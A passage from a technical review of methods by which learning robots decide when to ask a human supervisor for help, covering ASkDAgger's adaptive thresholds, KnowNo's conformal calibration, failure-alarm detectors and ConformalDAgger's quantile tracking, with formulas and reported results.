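| 60% | 6% | 92% |
| 20% | 2% | 75% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0% |

In the last row, the robot reaches 95% success by itself, so an algorithm with a success target needs only the random requests described below. With a sensitivity target, the algorithm still aims to catch 90% of the failures, however rare they become.

None of the three targets directly limits the supervisor's workload. If the score is no better than chance, catching 90% of failures means asking about 90% of plans. A poor score therefore leads to more requests under a sensitivity target, rather than to more missed failures as it would under a request budget.

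### A verdict on the robot's plan

When ASkDAgger's robot asks for help, it shows the supervisor its plan, for instance by marking on a camera image where it will pick up an object and where it will put it down. The supervisor either approves the plan or rejects it and demonstrates a better one. An approval shows that the request was a false alarm, which an immediate takeover would have hidden. A rejection means the request caught a failure, so the algorithm gets an example of failure without the robot carrying out the plan.

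ASkDAgger only works for decisions that a person has time to inspect, and a supervisor could not approve every small movement of a robot arm. Luijkx and colleagues designed it for robots that already have skills such as grasping or inserting and need to learn where and how to apply them.

Misses remain hidden because nobody judges a plan that the robot carries out without asking. An earlier method, *PARTNR* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2022), had the supervisor watch for them. It estimated sensitivity over a recent window and moved the threshold in proportion to the gap between the estimate and a target of 0.9. But it counted any action the supervisor didn't correct as a success, so the estimate would be too high if the supervisor looked away. ASkDAgger replaces the watching with a statistical estimate and random checks.

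### How the algorithm sets the threshold

Every plan has an uncertainty score u between 0 and 1, and the robot asks for help if u is at or above the threshold. The algorithm recomputes the threshold before each decision from its record of past scores, verdicts and model updates.

ASkDAgger first selects a window of recent records that goes back far enough to include a minimum number of relevant verdicts, which was 15 in the simulated robot tasks. For a sensitivity target, the relevant verdicts are rejections. If 40% of a robot's plans would fail and it asks the human about 90% of those, it collects 15 rejections in about 42 plans. If only 4% would fail, it needs about 417 plans. The window therefore has to cover a longer and more varied stretch of training as the robot improves.

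Next, the algorithm corrects the older scores for the effects of retraining. It fits a straight line to the scores as a function of the number of updates and shifts each score along it:

u′ = u + w(K − k)

Here w is the slope of the line, K is the current update and k is the update at which the robot produced the score. If scores fall by 0.01 per update, a score of 0.50 from eight updates ago becomes 0.42. This correction takes less computation than AIM's method of rescoring every stored state, but it shifts the scores of good and bad plans by the same amount. If retraining lowers the robot's uncertainty about its good plans and leaves its uncertainty about bad ones unchanged, the corrected scores of the failures will be too low. The threshold will then also be too low, and the robot will ask the human for help more often than it needs to.

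The algorithm then fills in the missing outcomes. It fits a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of failure at each score:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(au + b))

where a and b are fitted to the supervisor's verdicts. For each plan that nobody checked, the algorithm draws "failure" or "success" at random with the probability given by the curve. It chooses a threshold that catches the required share of all failures, both known and filled in. Because the result depends on the random draws, it repeats this step several times and uses the median threshold.

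Suppose the window contains 20 rejected plans and 40 unchecked plans that each have a 10% estimated chance of failure. A typical draw adds four failures, making 24. To catch 87.5% of them, the threshold has to fall between the 21st and 22nd highest failure scores. Using only the 20 known failures, the algorithm would put the threshold near the 17th or 18th highest score. If the four hidden failures score below that threshold, it would catch only 71% to 75% of the 24.

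The threshold is still a quantile, in this example the 0.125 quantile of the failures' scores. ThriftyDAgger and AIM compute their thresholds from the scores of both good and bad states, which ties those thresholds to a request rate.

### Random requests as an audit

Fitting the logistic curve requires verdicts on plans with low scores, but the threshold only makes the robot ask about plans with high scores. ASkDAgger's robot therefore also asks at random, with a fixed probability p at every decision.

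These requests catch some failures too, so the algorithm has to allow for them. Let s be the threshold's own sensitivity, the share of failures that score above it. The remaining share, 1 − s, falls below the threshold, and random requests catch a fraction p of it. Total sensitivity is therefore

S = s + p(1 − s)

and the threshold has to achieve

s = (S − p) / (1 − p)

For a target of 0.9 and p = 0.2, this gives s = 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. Out of 1,000 failures, the threshold catches 875, and random requests catch 25 of the other 125.

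Total sensitivity can't fall below p, since random requests alone catch that share of failures. Random requests also interrupt sound plans, so if the threshold lets a share q of sound plans proceed, total specificity is q(1 − p). With p = 0.2, it can't exceed 0.8.

The extra requests can take up a lot of the supervisor's time. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 plans would fail, and that a threshold with s = 0.875 flags 35 of these along with 160 sound plans. Of the 805 plans below the threshold, the robot asks about 161 at random, and on average these include one of the five remaining failures. The supervisor then answers 356 requests instead of 195 and catches 36 failures instead of 35. Lowering the threshold slightly would probably catch the extra failure with far fewer requests, so the random requests are mainly useful for showing how often low-scoring plans fail.

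### Tests on handwritten digits

Luijkx and colleagues first tested the algorithm on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. An image classifier replaced the robot, and the correct labels replaced the supervisor. The classifier received 128 new images per step for 468 steps, and retrained every five steps on the images whose labels it had requested. Its uncertainty was one minus the highest probability it gave to any digit, averaged over 16 runs with random parts of the network switched off. The random request rate was 0.1.

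They tried nine sensitivity targets, from 0.1 to 0.9, with ten runs for each. Average sensitivity came within 0.007 of the target every time. They also ran the algorithm without each of its two regressions:

| Target | Full algorithm | Without filled-in outcomes | Without corrected scores | False alarms, full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.236 | 0.448 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.350 | 0.655 | 27% |
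| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.628 | 0.880 | 45% |

The last column is the share of correct classifications that triggered a request, calculated from the published sensitivity and a combined measure of sensitivity and specificity. Filling in the missing outcomes made the biggest difference. Without it, the share of errors missed at the highest target rose from 10% to 37%.

Catching 90% of the classifier's errors required requesting help on 45% of the images it would have classified correctly. Random requests explain only a small part of these false alarms, because the share was still 44% when Luijkx and colleagues halved the random rate to 0.05. Most of the false alarms occurred because the score did not separate errors well from correct answers.

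The algorithm also tracked all nine specificity targets. The highest was 0.9, the maximum possible with a random rate of 0.1, so meeting it required the threshold to flag no correct classifications. With success targets, requests became rarer as the classifier improved and reached a minimum once the classifier could meet the target alone. This decline is more reliable than AIM's because the threshold here responds to how often the classifier is right.

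However, digits are an easy test for the gating algorithm because the images arrive in random order and in large numbers, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. A robot makes far fewer decisions between updates, and if it drops an object, its next decision can be harder.

### Simulated manipulation: gains from gating and from reused plans

For the robot tests, Luijkx and colleagues used CLIPort, a policy that takes a written command and scores every pixel of a camera image as a place to pick something up or put it down. Its tasks were to pack shapes or household objects into a box, or to put coloured blocks into bowls. They trained ten policies from scratch on each of four tasks, with 300 demonstrations per policy, a sensitivity target of 0.9 and p = 0.2. The supervisor was a program that tested each plan in the simulator and then reset the scene.

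Sensitivity stayed close to the target on all four tasks. It was measured over windows of 50 failures, so chance alone would typically move it by about four percentage points.

The paper also compares ASkDAgger with versions of ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger rebuilt for CLIPort. The rebuilt SafeDAgger is only loosely related to the original, because it uses the policy's own value estimates instead of a separately trained classifier. ASkDAgger's policies did at least as well on objects named in the training commands and clearly better on objects that were not, and they needed fewer new demonstrations from the supervisor.

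Most of this advantage seems to come from reusing the robot's plans. An approved plan becomes a training example, and so can a rejected plan if it would have been right for another command. For example, if the robot is told to pack a triangle but plans to pack a ring, the supervisor can relabel the plan as a correct response to "pack the ring". ASkDAgger also trains the policy more often on recent mistakes that the robot made with confidence.

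One baseline used the same gating algorithm and kind of uncertainty score as ASkDAgger but did not reuse plans or prioritise examples, so ASkDAgger's lead over it can't come from the threshold. Luijkx and colleagues also ran ASkDAgger without relabelling, and found that relabelling improved average reward by 62% on the four tasks with unfamiliar objects. In the packing tasks, these objects were unfamiliar only in that no training command named them. Some were present in the training scenes as distractors, so when the robot grasped one by mistake, relabelling produced a demonstration with an object from the later test.

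A comparison with Where2Act, a method for learning where a robot can usefully push or pull an object, also suggests that the gate does little for generalisation. ASkDAgger, run without relabelled plans or supervisor demonstrations, did better than Where2Act on the furniture shapes used in training and worse on new ones. Where2Act takes random actions half the time, which gives it more varied experience.

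Prioritising examples helped when the task changed. After policies trained on two sets of shapes switched to household objects, both versions that prioritised examples did better than the version that did not. One of those two versions did not reuse plans.

Whether reusing plans saves effort depends on how much effort it takes to approve one. If approving a plan takes as much effort as demonstrating one, all the methods performed about equally well on familiar objects for the same total effort. If relabelling takes just as much effort, ASkDAgger required the most effort on those tasks.

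The comparison does not show whether ASkDAgger's threshold is better than ThriftyDAgger's quantiles at choosing when to ask. Luijkx and colleagues plotted sensitivity only for ASkDAgger, so the number of failures the other methods missed is unknown. A direct test would give both switching rules the same policy and score, and compare how many failures each misses at the same number of requests.

### Trials with real robots

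In the main real-world trial, a robot arm picked up bolts of four colours and inserted them at seven locations on a 3D-printed engine. The supervisor saw each uncertain plan on a screen and could approve, relabel or replace it. Over 150 demonstrations, sensitivity stayed near the target of 0.9. The combined success rate of robot and supervisor stayed high while the robot was still learning, and later most training examples were approved plans.

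Luijkx and colleagues timed the supervisor's responses from a 45-minute video:

| Response | Supervisor's time | Whole cycle, including the robot's work |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | 3.7 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Demonstrate a new plan | 7.0 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Relabel a rejected plan | 7.5 seconds | 8 seconds |

Relabelling adds so little time to the cycle because the robot does not carry out the relabelled plan. A false alarm takes less than four seconds of the supervisor's attention, so a high rate of false alarms is easier to tolerate here than with ThriftyDAgger's long interventions. But the benefit shrinks if the supervisor has to interrupt other work. If each switch takes 30 seconds, an approval takes about 34 seconds and a demonstration about 37.

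They also had Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, sort objects into bins for paper and organic waste. This showed that ASkDAgger can work with a commercial robot's built-in skills, but they reported no success rate or sensitivity for this task.

### When the estimated sensitivity is wrong

There is no proof that ASkDAgger will keep sensitivity close to its target. The estimate depends on the logistic curve, which assumes that the log-odds of failure change linearly with the score. The curve would fit poorly if the robot made many confident mistakes, such as consistently mixing up two similar bolts.

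In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the threshold caught 35 failures, and the algorithm estimated that five more fell below it. If 30 failures actually fell below it, random requests would catch six of them on average and miss 24. Total sensitivity would then be 41 out of 65, or 63%, instead of the intended 90%.

The random requests provide a check for this that does not rely on the curve. Since they cover a fifth of the plans below the threshold, six failures found there imply about 6 / 0.2 = 30 in total. The check is imprecise when failures are rare. With five failures below the threshold, there is a 33% chance that random requests find none of them. A lower random rate would save the supervisor time but make the check less precise.

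The verdicts also have to be right. If a tired supervisor approves a bad plan, the robot carries it out, the algorithm records it as sound, and the policy trains on it as a good example. Luijkx and colleagues list imperfect supervisors and the mental load of answering requests as subjects for future work. They also note that people can't always judge a plan before the robot acts. A verdict given afterwards still helps the algorithm estimate sensitivity, but it comes too late to prevent a failure.

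Li and colleagues object to any score that depends on the policy, because each update can make the threshold out of date. ASkDAgger keeps recalibrating its threshold, which requires some random requests. Li and colleagues' progress-based rule needs no recalibration. At its best settings, its average of sensitivity and specificity was at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks, compared with about 0.72 for ASkDAgger on digits at the 0.9 target. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and ASkDAgger's task is harder because it must judge a plan before the robot moves, when the supervisor can still prevent the mistake.

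## KnowNo and robot failure alarms: thresholds from a separate calibration set

Conformal prediction provides the kind of guarantee that ASkDAgger lacks. An engineer sets aside a calibration set, a collection of examples used only to choose the threshold, and picks the threshold by ranking their scores. Assuming new cases come from the same source as the calibration examples, this limits how often a new score will exceed the threshold, regardless of how good the scoring method is.

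### The corrected rank

Suppose there are N calibration scores and one new score, and every ordering of the N + 1 scores is equally likely. Statisticians call such scores exchangeable. Barring ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the sorted list, so the chance that it is no higher than the kth lowest calibration score is k / (N + 1). To keep the chance of exceeding the threshold at or below ε, the threshold has to be the score with rank

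k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For N = 400 and ε = 0.15, (N + 1)(1 − ε) is 340.85, so k = 341. A new score exceeds the 341st lowest with probability 60/401, just under 15%. The ordinary 0.85 quantile would be the 340th score, which a new score exceeds with probability 61/401, or 15.2%.

The correction matters more when the calibration set is small:

| Calibration examples | Ordinary rank | Chance of exceeding it | Corrected rank | Chance of exceeding it |
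|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 25% | 7 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 17 | 19% | 18 | 14.3% |
| 400 | 340 | 15.2% | 341 | 15.0% |

With five examples, the formula gives rank 6, which doesn't exist. A calibration set of N examples can support an ε no smaller than 1 / (N + 1).

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, which applies this rule to a robot that takes its plans from a language model. Suppose a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E for an option not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo uses the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The probability of a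 step's full text would work less well because it depends heavily on the text's length.

To calibrate the threshold, a person marks the correct option in each of N example situations. Each example's score is one minus the model's confidence in that option. Let q be the kth lowest of these scores. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks the person, who picks the correct option from those that remain or stops the robot if none is correct.

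For example, if q = 0.8, KnowNo keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, KnowNo keeps both and the robot asks for help. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 0.90, the robot would go ahead.

If the person always answers correctly, planning can fail only when KnowNo has dropped the correct option, which happens in at most a share ε of cases. ε therefore limits the residual risk, while ThriftyDAgger's α sets the rate of requests. The limit holds even if the model's confidences are poor, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, the share of correct plans stayed at about 87%, but the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help rose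 from 67% to 86%.

### An average over calibration sets

The 15% limit holds on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. Any particular set may contain too many easy examples, which makes the threshold too low and lets more failures through. For continuous scores drawn independently from one distribution, the share of new cases at or below the threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. With N = 400 and k = 341, its mean is 85.0% and its standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points. About 48% of calibration sets would give a failure rate above 15%, and one in a hundred would give a rate above about 19%.

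A robot's owner normally reuses a single calibration set, so Ren and colleagues made the calibration strict enough for the failure limit to hold for 99% of calibration sets. With 400 examples and a 15% limit, the threshold becomes the 357th lowest score instead of the 341st. This lowers the average failure rate to about 11%, but the robot has to ask for help more often.

### KnowNo's results in 2023

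Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in two settings. In the first, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, though the language model had information about only some of them. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed ambiguous instructions such as the one about the bowl. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that keeps the most likely options until their combined confidence reaches a chosen level. They tuned that level in simulation so that both methods produced the same number of correct plans.

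| Setting and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler rule | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0 |

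KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer requests for help than the simpler rule. But the robot still asked for help in 92% of the sorting trials, so the person made many of the choices. In the kitchen, the rate of completed tasks was 11 percentage points lower than the rate of correct plans. This is because the limit covers only the choice of a step, and the robot can still drop a plastic bowl that it correctly chose to pick up.

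Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for tasks with a single decision and four hours for tasks with several. That is a modest amount of time if the robot will keep doing the same kind of task.

### From a rate per step to a rate per run

KnowNo's robot makes only a few decisions in each task, but a robot arm may compute a new score at every timestep. A low rate of alarms per step can then become a high rate per run, meaning one attempt at a task. In a run of 175 steps, the length limit in ThriftyDAgger's ring task, a 1% chance of an alarm at each independent step gives

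1 − 0.99¹⁷⁵ ≈ 0.83

so 83% of runs would trigger at least one alarm. Scores on neighbouring steps are usually similar, which brings the figure down. If all the scores in a run rose and fell together, it would be only 1%. The rate per step therefore reveals little about how many runs will trigger an alarm.

Dividing the permitted rate by the number of steps is safe but wasteful. A limit of 5% per run would become 0.029% per step, and calibrating each step separately at that level would take at least 3,499 runs.

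It is better to reduce each calibration run to its highest score. A run raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so a threshold set from these maximums can limit the share of runs that raise an alarm. With 99 successful runs and a 5% limit, the corrected rank is 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest maximum. The minimum for a 5% limit is only 19 runs. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, since only the runs have to be exchangeable.

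Ren and colleagues did the equivalent for tasks with several decisions. They scored each calibration sequence by the model's lowest confidence in a correct option at any step. When the robot is running, the correct option passes the threshold at every step if its lowest confidence does. This also deals with the problem that a robot's choices affect what it sees next. As long as the correct option has passed, either the robot or the person chooses it, so the robot stays on the kind of sequence that the calibration set contains. It can leave only after the correct option fails to pass, and the limit already counts that miss.

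Using the maximum can let one demanding stage determine the threshold for the whole task. If a robot's score always peaks while it grasps an object, the threshold has to lie above most of those peaks. The detector will then miss a smaller but unusual rise while the arm is crossing empty space. Some detectors vary the threshold during a run, but this is hard when runs differ greatly in length.

### Robot failure alarms in 2026

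Several robot failure detectors published in 2026 set their thresholds from whole runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), for instance, describes setting each task's threshold at the 0.9 quantile of the maximum scores.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. They trained a world model on successful runs only. This network predicts what the robot's cameras and joint sensors will register next and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is the score, which they smoothed over 50 samples before taking the maximum for each run. They set the threshold using seven successful runs, with a 15% limit on false alarms. They tested it on seven other successful runs and nine failed ones, in most of which the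 robot dropped the cable. The monitor correctly classified 87.9% of successful runs and 95.1% of failed runs, averaged over 32 ways of dividing the 14 successful runs between calibration and testing.

With seven calibration runs, the corrected threshold for a 15% limit is the highest of the seven maxima. The expected rate of false alarms is then one in eight, or 12.5%, close to the 12.1% in the test. But the rate varies between calibration sets, and there is about an 8% chance (0.7⁷) that more than 30% of future successful runs will exceed the threshold. A technician also controlled the robot remotely throughout the test, so it doesn't show how well the monitor detects a learned policy's mistakes.

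*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, monitors learned policies. It combines two scores for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies pretrained on images and text. One score measures how far the policy's internal features are from those produced by its training data. The other measures how much the policy's latest planned movements differ from those it planned a moment earlier. An alarm goes off if either score exceeds its conformal threshold. If each threshold allows false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the two together can allow them in up to 10%, as with ThriftyDAgger's two calling tests.

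Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real-robot tasks, using two policies and about 80 runs per policy on each task. Disagreement between plans worked well when a failing robot moved jerkily, and the feature score was often better when the robot kept repeating a failed action. Combining the two was the most dependable approach across tasks but not always the best. On one block task, the combination scored 0.81 on a measure of detection accuracy (1 is perfect), while plan disagreement alone scored 0.95. The combination can also miss a robot that stops or ignores its instructions without moving jerkily, because neither score necessarily rises.

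Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, addressed a related blind spot by tracking the positions of objects relative to one another. Their detector can flag a misplaced cup even if the arm moves normally. Its threshold changes over the course of the task, and they call its level approximate because they used the ordinary quantile without the finite-sample correction. The detector flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps at a nominal 5%, and only 10 to 15% at a nominal 99%. Some of this gap arises because the nominal level refers to runs, while they counted steps. Their main threshold-based results average over nominal levels from 80% to 95%, which would permit false alarms in most successful runs. At such levels, the conformal threshold is still convenient for tuning the detector but no longer usefully limits errors.

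### False alarms and misses need different examples

Calibration limits errors only on the kind of case that the calibration set contains. Successful runs show how high the score goes when nothing is wrong, so they can be used to limit false alarms, but they contain no information about how high it goes before a failure. If the score were unrelated to failure, a detector with a 5% limit on false alarms would still meet that limit but would catch only about 5% of failures.

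Limiting misses requires examples of failure. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) obtained them by having a person watch a robot, usually in simulation, and stop each run when it became unsafe. The robot's state at that moment is an error state. In their simplest version, the score of a new state is its distance to the nearest recorded error state, and an alarm goes off if the score is at most r. To choose r, they measured the distance from each error state to its nearest neighbour among the others and set r to the kth lowest of these distances, with k given by the same formula as before.

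They proved that with this score the same error states can define the danger zone and calibrate its size, so none have to be set aside, which matters when failures are scarce. With 25 error states, the lowest possible limit on misses is 1/26, or 3.8%. For comparison, they calibrated standard classifiers on 10 of the 25, which raises the lowest possible limit to 1/11, or 9.1%. An improved version of their score reduces false alarms by also using the distance to the nearest safe state.

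The limit applies to whole runs without needing a maximum, because each unsafe run ends in one error state, and if that state lies in the danger zone, the alarm has gone off by then. If a share β of runs would become unsafe, the risk of an unsafe run without warning is at most εβ. In a simulation of a quadcopter flying among unknown obstacles, β was 52%. With ε = 0.2, at most 10.4% of runs should end in a collision without warning, averaged over sets of training data. The 50 test flights with the warning system had no collisions but many alarms.

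An alarm counts as a success even if it goes off only at the error state, when it may be too late to help. The person labelling the runs can compensate by stopping them while a collision is still avoidable.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set limits on both kinds of error and counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the first apparent mistake. Their calibration set contains successful and failed runs. They tested a range of thresholds on it and kept those with strong enough evidence that both error rates met their targets. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of keeping a threshold that misses a target. If no threshold passes, the method abstains and reports to the engineer that the detector can't support the requested error rates.

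Podolinsky and colleagues ran 14 experiments in simulation, with different divisions of the tasks. Depending on the target, the method abstained in 4 to 7 of them. In the rest, both targets held on new runs of familiar tasks. A threshold based on maximum scores met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of experiments. This is roughly what one would expect from a limit that holds only on average over calibration sets, though they present it as a false sense of safety.

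Limits on both errors also make it possible to calculate how often an alarm is right. If a share π of runs fail, the detector catches at least a share β′ of failures, and false alarms occur in at most a share α of successful runs, then

P(failure given an alarm) ≥ πβ′ / (πβ′ + (1 − π)α)

With β′ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, this is 67% if one run in five fails, but only 14% if one in 50 does. As the robot fails less often, a larger share of its alarms may be false, even though the detector's error rates stay the same.

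### What happens after an alarm

KnowNo's requests go to a person, but most of these failure detectors either only raise an alert or trigger an automatic response:

| System | What sets the threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Situations with the correct option marked | A person chooses an option |
| Ward and colleagues | Successful runs | Alert only |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Conformal calibration without failure data | Alert only; human takeover is future work |
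| Rolland and colleagues | Successful demonstrations | Alert only |
| Feldman and colleagues | Error states flagged by a person | Alert, or automatic backup controller |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Successful and failed runs | Pause and automatic correction, in demonstrations |

Automatic recovery often means going back to an earlier position. In *Rewind-IL* (2026), a robot responds to a conformal alarm by returning to its latest verified safe state and restarting from there. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, had a robot arm retrace its recent movements and try again. They tried different alarm thresholds on the predicted probability of failure and chose values between 0.90 and 0.99. On a set of long simulated tasks, backtracking reduced the failures of three policies by 19%, 30% and 48%.

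A false alarm can ruin a run that would have succeeded. If a policy succeeds in a share S of runs and fails in a share F, and recovery rescues a share c of the failures but spoils a share b of the successes, the success rate changes by

cF − bS

For one policy on a set of easy tasks, S was 124 times F, so spoiling 1% of its successes would lose more runs than rescuing every failure would gain. For a weaker policy on the long tasks, S was only 1.6 times F, and recovery raised its success rate by 7.4 percentage points. Calling a person changes this calculation because a competent supervisor rarely spoils a good run, though a false alarm still takes up the supervisor's time.

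Even an early, accurate alarm may not help if the robot has no good response to it. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites one study in which alarms came too late or prompted unnecessary interventions. In another study it cites, the detector predicted failures early, but none of four interventions reliably improved success.

### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

All of these limits assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Ward and colleagues note that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior, among other things, can undermine this assumption over a long deployment. Podolinsky and colleagues found that, on tasks absent from calibration, their false-alarm target still held in 40% to 86% of the experiments in which the method did not abstain, compared with at most 21% for the threshold based on maximum scores, though neither result is backed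 by a proof.

Feldman and colleagues calculated how much a shift can cost. Let d measure the difference between the old and new distributions of error states, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The miss rate can then rise to

ε + (N / (N + 1)) × (2d − d²)

With 25 error states, ε = 0.05 and d = 0.1, the limit rises from 5% to 23%. The miss rate depends on whether the calibration set covers the ways the robot fails. In one simulation, the calibration errors came only from flights that started in one half of a room, and the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the collection flights started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the mix in testing.

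Retraining a policy deliberately causes this kind of shift. If training succeeds, the robot stops making its old mistakes, and the remaining failures are those least like the ones in the calibration set. Feldman and colleagues saw something similar when they changed the quadcopter's controller to avoid the danger zone at all times. Collisions fell only from 52% to 32%, and many of the remaining ones were at the corners of obstacles, outside the zone. Collisions fell to 14% when they instead left the controller unchanged until its planned path entered the zone, then switched to a backup that steered towards a recorded safe flight. Until the switch, the robot behaved as it had during data collection, so the alarm stayed calibrated.

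Limits on false alarms also become less reliable after retraining, since the new policy gives different scores even on successful runs. The simplest remedy is to collect a new calibration set after every update, but a 1% limit needs at least 99 runs each time, and Li and colleagues found calibration unstable with 20. Reusing runs from normal operation takes less work, but keeping only those that finished without an alarm would lower the threshold further each time, as in AIM. ConformalDAgger instead updates its quantile after each human correction, while the robot is still learning.

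## ConformalDAgger: a quantile updated after each human correction

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues designed ConformalDAgger for supervisors who change how they want a task done (*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, 2024). A person who demonstrated straight wipes across a whiteboard may later decide that a zigzag works better. The board looks the same, so novelty scores can stay low, and only the supervisor's actions reveal the change.

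ConformalDAgger needs no separate calibration set. It puts an interval around each action the robot proposes. Whenever the supervisor acts, the algorithm widens the next intervals if the supervisor's action fell outside the current one, and narrows them slightly if it fell inside. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide.

### Quantile tracking

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, described the method behind these adjustments, which they call quantile tracking. At each step t, a score s_t measures how far a prediction was from the right answer, and q_t is the current estimate of the scores' (1 − α) quantile. The update is

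q_(t+1) = q_t + γ(err_t − α)

where err_t is 1 if s_t exceeds q_t and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Here α is the share of answers that may fall outside the interval, not a request budget.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an uncovered answer raises q by 0.045 and a covered one lowers it by 0.005. Nine covered answers cancel one uncovered answer, so q stays near the value that leaves about one answer in ten uncovered, which is the 0.9 quantile. If the predictions get worse, uncovered answers become more common and q rises.

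The conformal methods in the previous section assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Quantile tracking only needs scores that stay between 0 and some limit B. If q rises above B, every answer is covered and q falls. If q drops below 0, no answer is covered and q rises. The total change in q equals γ times the sum of all the (err − α) terms, so if q can't go far, neither can the sum. After T steps, therefore,

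|uncovered share − α| ≤ (B + γ) / (γT)

For B = 1 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 21/T, or 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this result for any sequence of data, with no probabilistic assumptions.

Average coverage can hide periods of poor coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) proved in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that with a constant step size, the chance of covering the next answer keeps returning to values near 0 and near 1, even if the data always come from the same distribution. Shrinking the steps lets q settle but makes it respond slowly when the supervisor changes, so their theorem also allows the step size to grow again after a suspected change.

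### Labels that arrive only when the supervisor acts

Quantile tracking needs the right answer at every step, but the robot only learns what the supervisor would do when the supervisor acts. Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to this situation and called the result intermittent quantile tracking. Let p_t be the chance of receiving a label, meaning the supervisor's action, at step t. When a label arrives, the update is

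q_(t+1) = q_t + (γ/p_t)(err_t − α)

When no label arrives, q stays the same. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.2, a labeled step adds 0.225 to q if the action is uncovered and subtracts 0.025 if it is covered. Since only a fifth of the steps have labels, these changes average out to an increase of 0.045 or a decrease of 0.005 per step, the same as with a label at every step.

If p never varies, dividing by it just makes the steps larger. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Amazon's share price, the algorithm saw the true price 10% of the time. Dividing by p with a step setting of 0.1 and not dividing with a setting of 1.0 both gave 90.3% coverage and an average interval width of about 47.

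The division matters when labels are more common in some states than in others. Suppose the robot always asks for help in half of the steps, and 15% of the supervisor's actions in those steps are uncovered. In the other half, the robot receives labels 20% of the time, and 5% of the actions are uncovered. The overall share of uncovered actions is 10%, which matches the target, but the share among labelled steps is 13.3%, so q would keep rising without the division.

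### From interval width to a request

ConformalDAgger estimates the upper and lower sides of the interval separately for each component of an action, such as movement along each of three axes. The interval runs from a − q_lo to a + q_hi, where a is the robot's action. If each side leaves 10% of the supervisor's actions uncovered, the component lies outside its interval 20% of the time. A complete action has at least one component outside its interval even more often, unless every component is uncovered at the same steps. Setting α to 0.1 therefore doesn't put 90% of complete actions inside the interval.

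The paper's formula for these two sides has the inequality reversed. As printed, it counts covered actions as errors, so an implementation that followed it would widen the intervals whenever the robot was right. The paper's general definition of err is correct.

The robot compares the overall width u with a cutoff τ. The physical robot always asked for help when u exceeded τ. The simulated robot asked with probability

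r = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u − τ)))

with τ = 0.06 and β = 100. This gives a 12% chance of a request at a width of 0.04, 50% at 0.06 and 88% at 0.08.

The supervisor can also step in without a request, with probability h. The chance of a label is then

p = h + r − hr

For example, h = 0.2 and r = 0.5 give p = 0.6. After each episode, the algorithm adds the labelled states to the training data, retrains the policy and resets the quantile estimates to their starting values.

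### What the guarantee covers

With a constant step size, the expected share of uncovered actions differs from α by at most

(B/γ + 1/p_min) / T

where p_min is the smallest chance of a label at any step. The scores have to be bounded, and p has to stay above some fixed positive value. The algorithm must also know p correctly, and whether a label arrives must not depend on whether the supervisor's action would be covered, beyond what the state and history already reveal.

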